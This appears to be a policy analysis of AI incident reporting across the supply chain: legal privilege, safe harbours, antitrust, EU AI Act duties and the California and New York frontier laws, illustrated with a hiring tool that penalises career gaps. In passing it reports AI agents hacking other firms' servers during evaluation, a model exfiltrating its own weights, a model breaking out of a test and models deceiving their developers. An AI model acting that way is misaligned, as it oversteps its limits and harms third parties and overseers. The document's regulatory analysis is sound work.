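A developer might write in a notice, "We noticed on the 9th that the update was marking down career gaps, and we left it running until the 20th." Employers need those dates to find the affected applications, but an applicant's lawyer would also want them. Authorities can open an investigation in response to such a notice, customers can claim under their contracts, and injured people can sue. Rivals are less likely to do any of this, although a court may order them to hand over what they received.

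Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could invite litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society answered that reporting reduces that risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements has a record of its diligence. Her argument works for careful companies, but a company that ignored a warning would have a record of having received it, so some recipients may prefer not to receive warnings.

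The law can protect a reporter in several ways, and they suit incident sharing to very different degrees.

A developer that wants to keep *legal privilege* has a reason to tell as few people as possible about an incident. Privilege keeps confidential communications between clients and their lawyers out of evidence, and a related US rule covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Companies often have lawyers direct investigations for this reason. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company usually gives it up by sending the privileged document to outsiders. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, mainly because the bank would have commissioned a very similar one for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also given the report to dozens of employees and four regulators.

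*Confidentiality rules* apply to whoever receives a report. A law may forbid an agency to publish the report or exempt it from public-records requests. These rules can keep the report from journalists and competitors, but the agency can still investigate unless the law limits that too. The rules can also prevent the agency from warning the people harmed.

A *safe harbour* limits the legal consequences of reporting. A narrow one prevents the report from being used against the company in court, but an injured person can still prove the same facts from other evidence. A broad one shields the company from liability for the incident itself once it reports it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to the narrow kind. It barred lawsuits over the sharing of covered information about cyber threats and provided that giving such information to the federal government would not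 waive privilege, but a company could still be sued for careless security.

The main objection to safe harbours is that they shield negligence. An injured person usually has to prove that a particular company was at fault, and The Future Society describes this burden as nearly insurmountable when the harm comes from several companies' decisions. The incident report may be the only document that connects those decisions. Being allowed to use other evidence does little to help a rejected applicant if all of it is in the developer's logs and she doesn't know what to ask for.

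In the five-firm example from the previous section, a firm that disclosed an incident lost 5 units. Suppose 3 of those were compensation to the people harmed. A broad safe harbour would cut the firm's loss to 2, but those people would lose the 3 units. Defenders of the safe harbour can reply that without it the firm would stay silent, and the people harmed would get nothing anyway. That is a fair answer if nobody else would have discovered the fault, but a bad one if a journalist or a customer was about to find it, because the firm could report first and avoid compensation it would otherwise have paid.

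A narrow safe harbour avoids most of this problem, particularly if it excludes late reports and deliberate wrongdoing. The people harmed should still learn that an incident happened and when, so that they can look for other evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum also worries that what a company says in a voluntary exchange could trigger a duty to report to the authorities, which would make companies share less. But if everything a company shared there were exempt from reporting, it could use the exchange to keep a serious incident from regulators. The duty should depend on what happened, regardless of whether the company has told its peers.

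### Competition law

Competition law, or antitrust, matters mostly when the recipient is a rival. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, without weighing their effects, and judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits to competition against harms (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Felstead lists both incident sharing and pauses in development as useful kinds of collaboration. Pauses are the harder case legally because they restrict output.

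Telling rivals about the career-gap fault doesn't restrict anyone's output. The legal risk grows if the developer also tells them when the corrected model will go on sale, what it will cost or which customers complained, and it grows further if the rivals agree to delay their own releases. Warning the hiring-tool company raises almost no competition problem, but warning the cloud host might need some care because Amazon, Google and Microsoft host other developers' models and also train their own.

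Some evidence suggests that fear of antitrust law limits what companies discuss. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to talking about how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security, which reports the testimony, calls antitrust fears a central factor deterring cooperation on AI risks, though it says competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. The article's writers are not neutral, since they had developed a legislative proposal on the subject and given input on a bill now before Congress. The fear also does not seem to stop members from talking altogether, as they have shared safety information since 2025 under an agreement designed to comply with antitrust law.

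In September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the case as mostly about the events of September 12. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that this amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

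The suit is about the pace of development and does not challenge the exchange of incident reports. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The case could still affect incident sharing indirectly. If a court found a conspiracy based on public statements, company lawyers would probably become more nervous about private conversations among the same four firms.

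In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Amodei was mainly arguing for slower improvement in AI capabilities, which is much harder to reconcile with antitrust law than a warning about a fault.

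The request drew skepticism. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law allows companies to do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

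In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which it asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as necessary for public safety. The Chamber did not ask about incident reports, which might well have concerned the experts less.

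Several of them suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says how it views a proposed arrangement. These letters often take months, as Just Security notes, so they are too slow to help during an incident. A permanent exchange could request one letter about its rules and then operate under it, without requesting a new letter for each report.

A more serious weakness of guidance is that it does not bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law. Just Security made this argument in August, a few weeks before the subscribers sued. It also notes that the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year.

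Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill for AI in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would exempt exchanges of information about listed AI security risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Both developers and companies that build on their models could use the exemption. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address such a risk, and recipients would need internal controls on other uses of the information. The exemption would not cover exchanges of price or cost information. It would cover agreements to delay a model if the companies notified the Justice Department first, but the public could not obtain those notices.

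The bill would probably cover an exchange about AI agents breaking into another company's servers. It would not cover one about the career-gap fault, even if the tool is turning away women, because that fault isn't on the list. It also would not protect anyone from a negligence claim. A standing exchange with clear rules and a business review letter looks sufficient for ordinary faults. The bill makes more sense for severe dangers that companies must discuss within hours.

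### Too many reports

If everyone reports everything, the important reports may be hard to find. This is mostly a problem for authorities, which receive reports from the whole industry, but an employer with 30 AI products could also stop reading its suppliers' notices. The Frontier Model Forum says people ignore notices that lack context, prioritisation or clear relevance to their decisions.

A broad duty to report can work, but only if the authority can sort the reports it receives. Suppose its staff have time to read 100 reports a week. Under a narrow duty, the authority receives 100, of which two are serious, and staff read them all. Under a broad duty, it receives 2,000, of which six are serious. If staff choose 100 at random, they find an average of 0.3 serious cases a week, compared with two under the narrow duty. Now suppose they have a sorting method that flags 90% of the serious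 reports and 4% of the rest. It flags about 85 reports a week, which staff have time to read, and in most weeks those include five or six serious cases.

Thierer would avoid the problem by limiting reports to critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. The Future Society, like the Forum, would leave near misses to voluntary channels. Both approaches would leave recipients with fewer reports to read, but would probably miss the hiring fault. An employer that noticed anything would report only that its shortlist looked slightly odd, and nobody would class that as critical. Sidhu and colleagues report the counterargument that some harms look insignificant alone but become severe when added together.

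An authority could count minor reports without reading them closely. Four thousand complaints about odd hiring shortlists would stand out if they all began after the same model update. For this to work, each report has to identify the model and version. But many employers don't know which model is in the product they bought, so the system provider would have to add this information before passing the report on.

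Tight deadlines also produce poor reports. The Forum warns that companies will give premature and unreliable accounts if a deadline assumes they have already found the root cause. The usual answer is a short first notice and a fuller one later. The recipient then has to match the two, and a company may lose interest in writing the second once the fault is gone.

### Who hears first

Under all the limits discussed so far, some people learn about an incident before others. Suppose the chatbot platform warns its ten biggest customers on Monday and everyone else on Friday. The hiring-tool company is small, so it hears on Friday. On Wednesday, one of the employers it serves fills a vacancy, and a woman with a career gap misses out on the job because of a fault that the ten biggest customers have known about since Monday.

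Telling large customers first is defensible because they have security staff and confidentiality agreements and can protect many users at once. According to Just Security, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to model access when it gave trusted partners a preview version of Mythos so that they could strengthen their defences. But a customer's size is a poor measure of its need to know, and the company deciding whom to tell may favour the customers it least wants to lose.

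Supporters of the Schiff and Banks bill say that legal protection would help the public too. In a statement from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". But they would lose that excuse only with each other, and the bill would not require any of them to tell a customer or an injured person anything.

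A developer can reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria for early notice and setting a maximum head start. It can also issue the basic warning separately from the technical details. Few attackers would benefit from learning that a hiring tool has been marking down applicants with career gaps since a particular date, so the developer could give everyone that warning on the same day, even if only a few companies received its analysis of the cause.

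The applicants would still be hard to reach, because an employer that writes to them may expose itself to legal claims. A fixed deadline for telling people who have been harmed would help, as long as someone checks that employers meet it.

The table below applies these arguments to each part of an incident report. It is a suggested default, but a law or contract may require a company to tell more people or tell them sooner.

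| Detail | Before a fix | Once a fix is ready | After most users have the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a fault exists, when it began and what to do for now | Cloud host, system providers, deployers, authorities and people harmed; the public too, if this would not help attackers | Rivals and researchers | Public |
| A harmless test that shows the fault | Cloud host, system providers, authorities | Deployers, rivals, researchers | Public |
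| A method that attackers could copy | The few organisations that can block it or may have the same flaw, under embargo | Other system providers and vetted researchers, under embargo | Public, unless many copies remain that nobody can fix |
| The cause, such as a training change | Authorities, if they need it; the data supplier, if its data is suspect | Rivals, in general terms | Public, in general terms |
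| Real conversations or job applications | The person concerned; an investigator bound to secrecy | The same | Anyone else only with that person's consent |
| What the company knew, and when | Authorities | People harmed | Public, if the harm was serious |
| Prices, release plans and customer names | Authorities, if relevant; not rivals | The same | The same |

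## What EU law requires of each party in the chain

Under the EU's AI Act, whom a company must tell about an incident depends on its role. The Act has two separate sets of rules. One binds the companies that make, supply and use *high-risk AI systems*, which are products for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, or AI that serves as a safety part in regulated goods such as lifts. The other binds the developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

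The table shows who must tell whom, with the dates that matter for a hiring tool.

| Who must tell | Whom | About what | How soon | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, Article 26(5) | System provider, then importer or distributor and authorities | A serious incident | Immediately | 2 December 2027 |
| System provider, Article 73 | Market surveillance authority | A serious incident | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026, on paper |
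| System provider, Article 20 | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers | Repair or recall of a system that breaks the Act's rules | No separate deadline | 2 December 2027 |
| Maker of a general-purpose system, Article 25(2) | A company that turns it into a high-risk system | What that company needs in order to comply | No deadline | 2 December 2027 |
| Supplier of a model, tool or service, Article 25(4) | System provider | Whatever their written agreement specifies | As agreed | 2 December 2027 |
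| Developer of a systemic-risk model, Article 55(1)(c) | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |

### From the employer to the authorities

An employer that identifies a serious incident has to inform the hiring-tool company "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the European Commission's draft guidance. If the company doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the company's obligations. An authority is then told about the incident, but the employer can hardly investigate the model behind the tool because it has no direct access to it.

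Article 26(5) also applies before anything serious has happened. A deployer with reason to think that a system may present a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, must stop using it and tell both the authority and the provider or distributor. Few other provisions in the Act require notice of something like a near miss.

The system provider then reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. *Article 73* gives the provider 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a "widespread infringement" or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A widespread infringement is roughly one that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, notify the Commission, and tell the public bodies that protect fundamental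 rights if those rights are involved.

The tool's other customers learn nothing from these steps unless the authority orders a recall or issues a warning. Even the exchange between national authorities looks unfinished. In the draft guidance, the section on the Commission's role is a single line that mentions an alert system.

Which authority receives a report can depend on the kind of harm. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, as for energy and water supply, the AI Act report covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI system that rations electricity causes a dangerous blackout, the operator reports it under the infrastructure rules. If the system instead systematically cuts off low-income areas, an example from the draft guidance, the report would go to the authority under the AI Act. An event that did both could lead to a separate report to each authority.

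In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, added another reporting route. A company that develops both the model and the high-risk system generally reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where people were harmed. For example, if a hiring tool rejected applicants in Poland and its developer's representative was in Ireland, the law would guarantee notice only to the Irish authority.

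Article 20 is the Act's clearest duty to inform parties downstream. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This duty depends on non-compliance, so it can arise without a serious incident. For example, high-risk systems must perform consistently, and an unexplained shift in the hiring tool's rankings might break that rule even if no protected group is harmed.

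The rejected applicant is told much less. Employers will have to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk AI system, and a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. She can also complain to an authority. But no article requires anyone to tell her that the tool was faulty when she applied.

### What is in force in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 20, 25 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so the duty to report to authorities has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

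However, Article 73 appears to apply to almost no one until December 2027, although no court has ruled on this. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The European Union also kept an exemption for older products and moved its cut-off date. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every hiring tool on sale today is in that position.

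If the hiring-tool company launches before the deadline and never redesigns its tool, the exemption may keep it outside the rules indefinitely. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) It is hard to say whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change in the *tool's* design, because the product now ranks people differently even though the company has changed nothing. If it doesn't count, the exemption covers the kind of failure in the hiring case.

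The developer's duty is much further along. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. For now, the developer has the clearest legal duty to report an incident, although it is the party furthest from the people harmed.

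### What developers promise under the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) requires developers to track, document and report "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out the details of incident reporting. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply, or they can show this by other means.

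Signatories promise to look for incidents by checking sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also promise to help others report incidents, including companies that build on or modify the model and ordinary users, by telling them about direct channels to the developer or the authorities. The Code qualifies this with "if available", so it's unclear whether a developer without a channel has to create one.

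The deadline for the first report depends on what happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying out its own
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

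A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger a report. The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of its role, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. Related patterns the developer has found, such as data on near misses, can come later. So can a root cause analysis, which partly addresses the worry that tight deadlines produce unreliable explanations. While the incident is unresolved, the developer updates the report at least every four weeks. It files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keeps the records for at least five years.

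If a developer learns on 1 March that attackers used its model in a serious breach, its first report is due by 6 March. If it files on 6 March and the incident is still unresolved, it must send an update by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware of its *model's* involvement. This is fair to the developer, which can't report what it doesn't know, but it makes the start date depend on people further down the chain. If an applicant's complaint takes five weeks to pass through the employer, the hiring-tool company and the platform, the fifteen days begin only when it reaches the developer. Until December 2027, Article 26(5) doesn't oblige the employer to pass the complaint on.

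Under Commitment 9, developers report near misses only as patterns that may be connected to an incident that did happen. A developer that narrowly avoids a disaster does not have to report that near miss on its own.

The Commission has also published a reporting template for systemic-risk models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make company lawyers slightly less worried about filing.

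Under Commitment 9, a developer's reports go only to the AI Office and national authorities. The commitment mentions the companies that build on the model as sources of information, but does not oblige the developer to warn them. A developer could therefore describe the career-gap fault fully to the AI Office and meet every deadline without telling the chatbot platform.

An incident counts as resolved only once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to address the related systemic risks. When a fault affects thousands of products, this is difficult to do without contacting the companies that make them. But a developer that hosts its own model can replace the faulty version without explaining why. The career-gap fault would then stop, but the hiring-tool company wouldn't know to recheck three months of rejected applications.

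Article 53(1)(b) comes a bit closer. It requires developers to give companies that integrate a model up-to-date documentation on its capabilities and limitations. If the developer knows that the model now penalises career gaps, the documentation should arguably mention it. But documentation doesn't work as an alert, because it has no incident deadline and a busy company may not reread it after every update.

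### Incidents that may not be reportable

Even the duty to inform the AI Office may have gaps. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office as well as to the public, but Bastians and Herbosch warn that the Act may not require a company to report the next such event. The Act's wording gives several reasons to take this concern seriously.

The Act's definition of a serious incident lists four harms, and a cybersecurity breach by itself is not one of them. A break-in that exposes some data and does little lasting damage may not amount to serious harm to property. The Code lists serious breaches, but a developer that hasn't signed it could argue that the Act itself requires less.

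The Act's duties may not apply to a model that is still being tested. The models in the Hugging Face case were in an internal evaluation, and a developer may argue that the duties begin only when it puts a model on the market. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* suggests otherwise, because it refers to serious incidents that the "development or use" of a model causes, but recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create duties on their own. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. But Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend when models under test reach real-world systems.

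It is also unclear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. In September the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* described this as a failure to follow the reporting rules, but acknowledged that the law isn't entirely clear about the severity threshold.

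These arguments may soon get an answer. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October. Three days later, Constantin (2026) relayed Euronews' report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers were still disputing how far the Act reaches. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the main developments.

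The uncertainty seems greatest for the incidents an authority would most want to hear about early. For example, a model that breaks out of a test and does limited damage may have shown what it could do after release. A developer in doubt can always report voluntarily, since an unnecessary report is a small burden compared with an investigation. But the duty is weak if it works only when companies choose to interpret it broadly.

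### What suppliers owe the companies they supply

Article 25 is the important provision for the hiring-tool company because it could make upstream companies share what they know. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies an input to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) doesn't list what that information is.

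The Omnibus strengthened the provision by adding "AI model" to the inputs that the article names and by making breaches subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The exemption for suppliers that publish free and open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore need an agreement with companies that download it and build high-risk products, even though the developer may not know who they are.

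Article 25(2) applies when a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original maker must cooperate with that company. Since the European Union rewrote the provision in July, this cooperation must include documentation, targeted access for testing and, where relevant, information on "known limitations and failure modes". The original maker is exempt if it clearly states that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

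*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how Article 25 could work in practice. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities, published the paper in June, before the EU formally adopted the Omnibus. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series, but are not responsible for its contents. Some of these companies supply AI to others, so they may have an interest in the paper's recommendation to narrow suppliers' duties.

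#### Direct agreements or a chain

Schnurr compares two arrangements for sharing information. In a *bilateral* arrangement, every supplier deals directly with the company that makes the high-risk product. In a *chain-based* arrangement, each company deals only with its immediate supplier, which collects what it needs from its own supplier. In the hiring case, the developer would deal directly with the hiring-tool company under the bilateral arrangement and through the chatbot platform under the chain-based one.

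Article 25(4) seems to favour bilateral agreements, since it mentions only the high-risk provider and its suppliers. But these agreements quickly become too numerous to manage. Suppose six suppliers contribute to a chatbot platform, and 200 companies build high-risk products on it. If every supplier signed with every company, there would be 6 × 200 = 1,200 agreements, compared with 6 + 200 = 206 if everyone signed with the platform instead. Adding a seventh supplier would then take one more agreement rather than 200.

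The larger problem is that the companies in many of those 1,200 pairs don't know of each other. A company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and a supplier may not know that its component has ended up in a hiring tool. Schnurr therefore prefers the chain. It uses existing contracts and what each company knows about its neighbours, and it adjusts more easily when the value chain changes. The paper finds some legal support in a recital that refers to inputs the provider has "incorporated" into its system.

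However, a warning can be lost or delayed at each step of a chain. There are four handovers between the developer and the employer, through the cloud host, the platform and the hiring-tool company. If each company has a 90% chance of passing a warning on, the employer has about a 66% chance of receiving it. If each handover takes three days, the warning arrives after 12 days. A direct notice would avoid both problems, which is an argument for keeping a bilateral option for urgent warnings even if ordinary documentation goes through the chain.

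#### Only direct contractual partners

Schnurr's most important proposal is to limit duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system concerning that system. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service, but it couldn't rely on that clause if it had such a contract and had knowingly accepted the use, for instance after marketing its product for that purpose. Schnurr argues that without these limits, rules designed for high-risk products would spread to ordinary digital services, and suppliers might refuse to serve areas such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

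The worry is reasonable for a weather service or a search engine, but less convincing for the developer of the model that does the ranking. In the hiring case, the developer's contract is with the cloud host or the platform. The proposal would leave the developer with no duty to the hiring-tool company under Article 25(4). The article doesn't oblige it to tell the platform anything either, because the platform isn't the high-risk provider. The legal duty would apply only at the bottom of the chain, and companies further up would rely on private contracts.

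Schnurr recognises that Article 25(4) largely does not address these upstream exchanges and asks for guidance on how far the duties should pass along the chain. But the two recommendations conflict, because chain-based sharing works only if companies higher up have to take part, and the direct-contract limit exempts them. A better version would keep the chain and require each supplier to pass safety notices to its own customers, whether or not it knows what they build. The Omnibus also names models explicitly, which makes it harder to read the article as excluding their developers.

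Limits on *requests* are easier to defend. Suppliers would have to answer only requests tied to a specific obligation of the high-risk provider, and the provider could ask more about inputs that strongly affect the product's risks than about those that barely do. A hiring-tool company could then ask the model's developer many questions about how the model assesses people, but ask the data-storage service only a few.

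#### Who starts the exchange, and how private it is

Schnurr thinks written agreements should combine push and pull. Push suits information that the recipient doesn't know exists, such as a change in a model. Pull suits questions about the recipient's own situation, such as an investigation into one employer's rejected applications. The hiring-tool company would need both, because it can't ask about an update nobody has mentioned, and the developer can't guess which test results matter for recruitment.

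The paper also sorts information by sensitivity into three modes of sharing:

- *Public disclosure* for general facts, such as what an input does and which version the description covers. One web page replaces hundreds of identical letters.
- *Bilateral exchange*, usually under a confidentiality agreement, for test results and anything specific to one customer's product.
- *Authorities or a trusted third party* for the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, internal procedures and data sources. The recipient checks the information and gives the high-risk provider an assurance without the details.

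The third mode has a legal difficulty, because Article 25(4) frames the duty as owed to the high-risk provider. Companies could probably agree by contract to use a private third party, but letting a supplier satisfy the duty by informing a regulator would need official guidance, because it changes who is owed the information. The third mode would also be of limited use in an incident, because the hiring-tool company needs to know that the career-gap fault exists and when it began, rather than that somebody has examined it.

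#### Services that join at the last moment

Written agreements seem poorly suited to AI agents. An agent that checks a candidate's qualifications may query a search engine, a university's website and a map service, and these connections exist only while it works. Schnurr describes them as "at runtime". The people who run the web services don't know that they're contributing to a high-risk system, and the hiring-tool company can't easily negotiate with every site the agent might visit.

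The open-source exemption doesn't clearly help either, since a free website isn't necessarily under an open-source licence. Schnurr leaves open whether the law exempts such services, but the direct-contract limit would remove most of them from the duty. The limit makes sense here, but if a search engine starts returning false information about applicants, its operator will have no Article 25(4) duty to warn anyone, so the hiring-tool company has to detect the change itself.

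#### When an incident happens

Article 73 requires the system provider to investigate a serious incident and cooperate with the authorities. Schnurr points out that it puts no matching duty on anyone else in the chain. The developer, the cloud host and the platform have to help only to the extent that Article 25(4) requires it, so the parties may end up disputing that article's scope during an investigation, when a dispute would be especially disruptive.

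The paper suggests that in these cases the system provider should be able to request information as soon as it suspects a serious incident. Suppliers might promptly share updates, corrective measures, recall decisions and reports of incidents connected to their input, including incidents in other products that use it. Reports about other products are probably the most valuable of these. If the model has already marked down applicants with career gaps in a rival's hiring tool, a notice would let the hiring-tool company check its own tool before it harmed anyone.

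For ordinary monitoring, suppliers might also share newly found risks and weaknesses, conditions that worsen performance, and relevant logs. Logs are a particular problem because a company that reaches a model over the internet usually can't see the ones the supplier keeps. Information should also go upstream, so that suppliers learn what their inputs have done in other people's products.

Schnurr expects contracts to leave gaps, because a small company may lack the bargaining power to get good terms and voluntary cooperation can fail just when an incident makes it necessary. The paper proposes that agreements state in advance what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide information, with further mechanisms as a fallback. It also suggests an industry database of incidents, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms.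 A standard clause requiring suppliers to forward safety notices would be an easy first step.

### The hiring tool under these rules

Suppose the hiring-tool company puts its product on the market in January 2028, after the postponed duties have begun, and a model update then causes the career-gap fault.

This may be a serious incident. Career gaps aren't a protected characteristic, but women take more breaks to care for children, so the tool may be rejecting them disproportionately. The European Commission's draft guidance gives a similar example of a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. If the tool's effect on women is large and widespread, the company should probably treat it as reportable.

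An employer that notices the fault has 24 hours to tell the hiring-tool company. The company then has up to 15 days to report to the authority. If the tool is harming women in three or more member states at once, the fault might count as a widespread infringement, and the company would have only two days. Under the 15-day deadline, with another seven days for the authority to act, more than three weeks could pass between the employer's discovery and an official response.

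The hiring-tool company wants to return to the old model. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance counts software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations. A brief notice before the switch should be enough. But Article 73 doesn't put the same restriction on the developer, which could retire the faulty version the next morning and remove the best evidence of what went wrong.

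Article 20 also requires the company to warn the other employers if the tool no longer complies with the Act. This step is the most likely to help applicants, since those employers can then reopen discarded applications without waiting for the authority.

If the developer discovers the fault first, the result is worse. Assuming its model has systemic risk and it follows the Code, the developer must tell the AI Office within 15 days of suspecting that the model has led to discrimination. It doesn't have to tell the platform or the hiring-tool company unless a contract requires it. The AI Office would know which model was faulty but might not know which hiring tools use it, and the companies that make those tools wouldn't know about the fault or the report.

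An employer that pastes CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the hiring tool may become the provider of a high-risk system, because, as Schnurr notes, using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would likely change its intended purpose. The employer would then have to investigate and report incidents itself. It could ask the chatbot's maker for help under Article 25(2), unless the terms of service had ruled out such uses.

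If the same fault occurred earlier, in December 2026, the employer would have no duty under the Act to tell the hiring-tool company. That company would have no duty to warn other employers and, on the most natural reading, no duty to report under Article 73. An older EU regulation on market surveillance may help, as it requires providers to inform authorities when they have reason to believe that an AI system, high-risk or not, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The developer would already have a duty to the AI Office, but it would first have to learn of the discrimination, and nobody who could see it would be required to tell the developer.

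## What US law, federal agencies and voluntary codes require

The two main US state laws on AI incidents, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would not require anyone to report the career-gap fault. They cover only critical safety incidents, a category for catastrophes, injuries and models that deceive their developers. The developer reports such an incident to one state office, which decides what other parts of the government to tell. This is much simpler than the EU process.

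### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Models trained with less computing power fall outside the law, however capable they are. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions but gives developers much less time to report incidents.

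| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How soon | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
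| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who else may see the report | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other government bodies; the office must consider sending it to the attorney general |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt, including copies held by other government bodies |
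| Yearly summary | From 1 January 2027, to the legislature and governor | From 1 January 2028, to the governor and senior legislators |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

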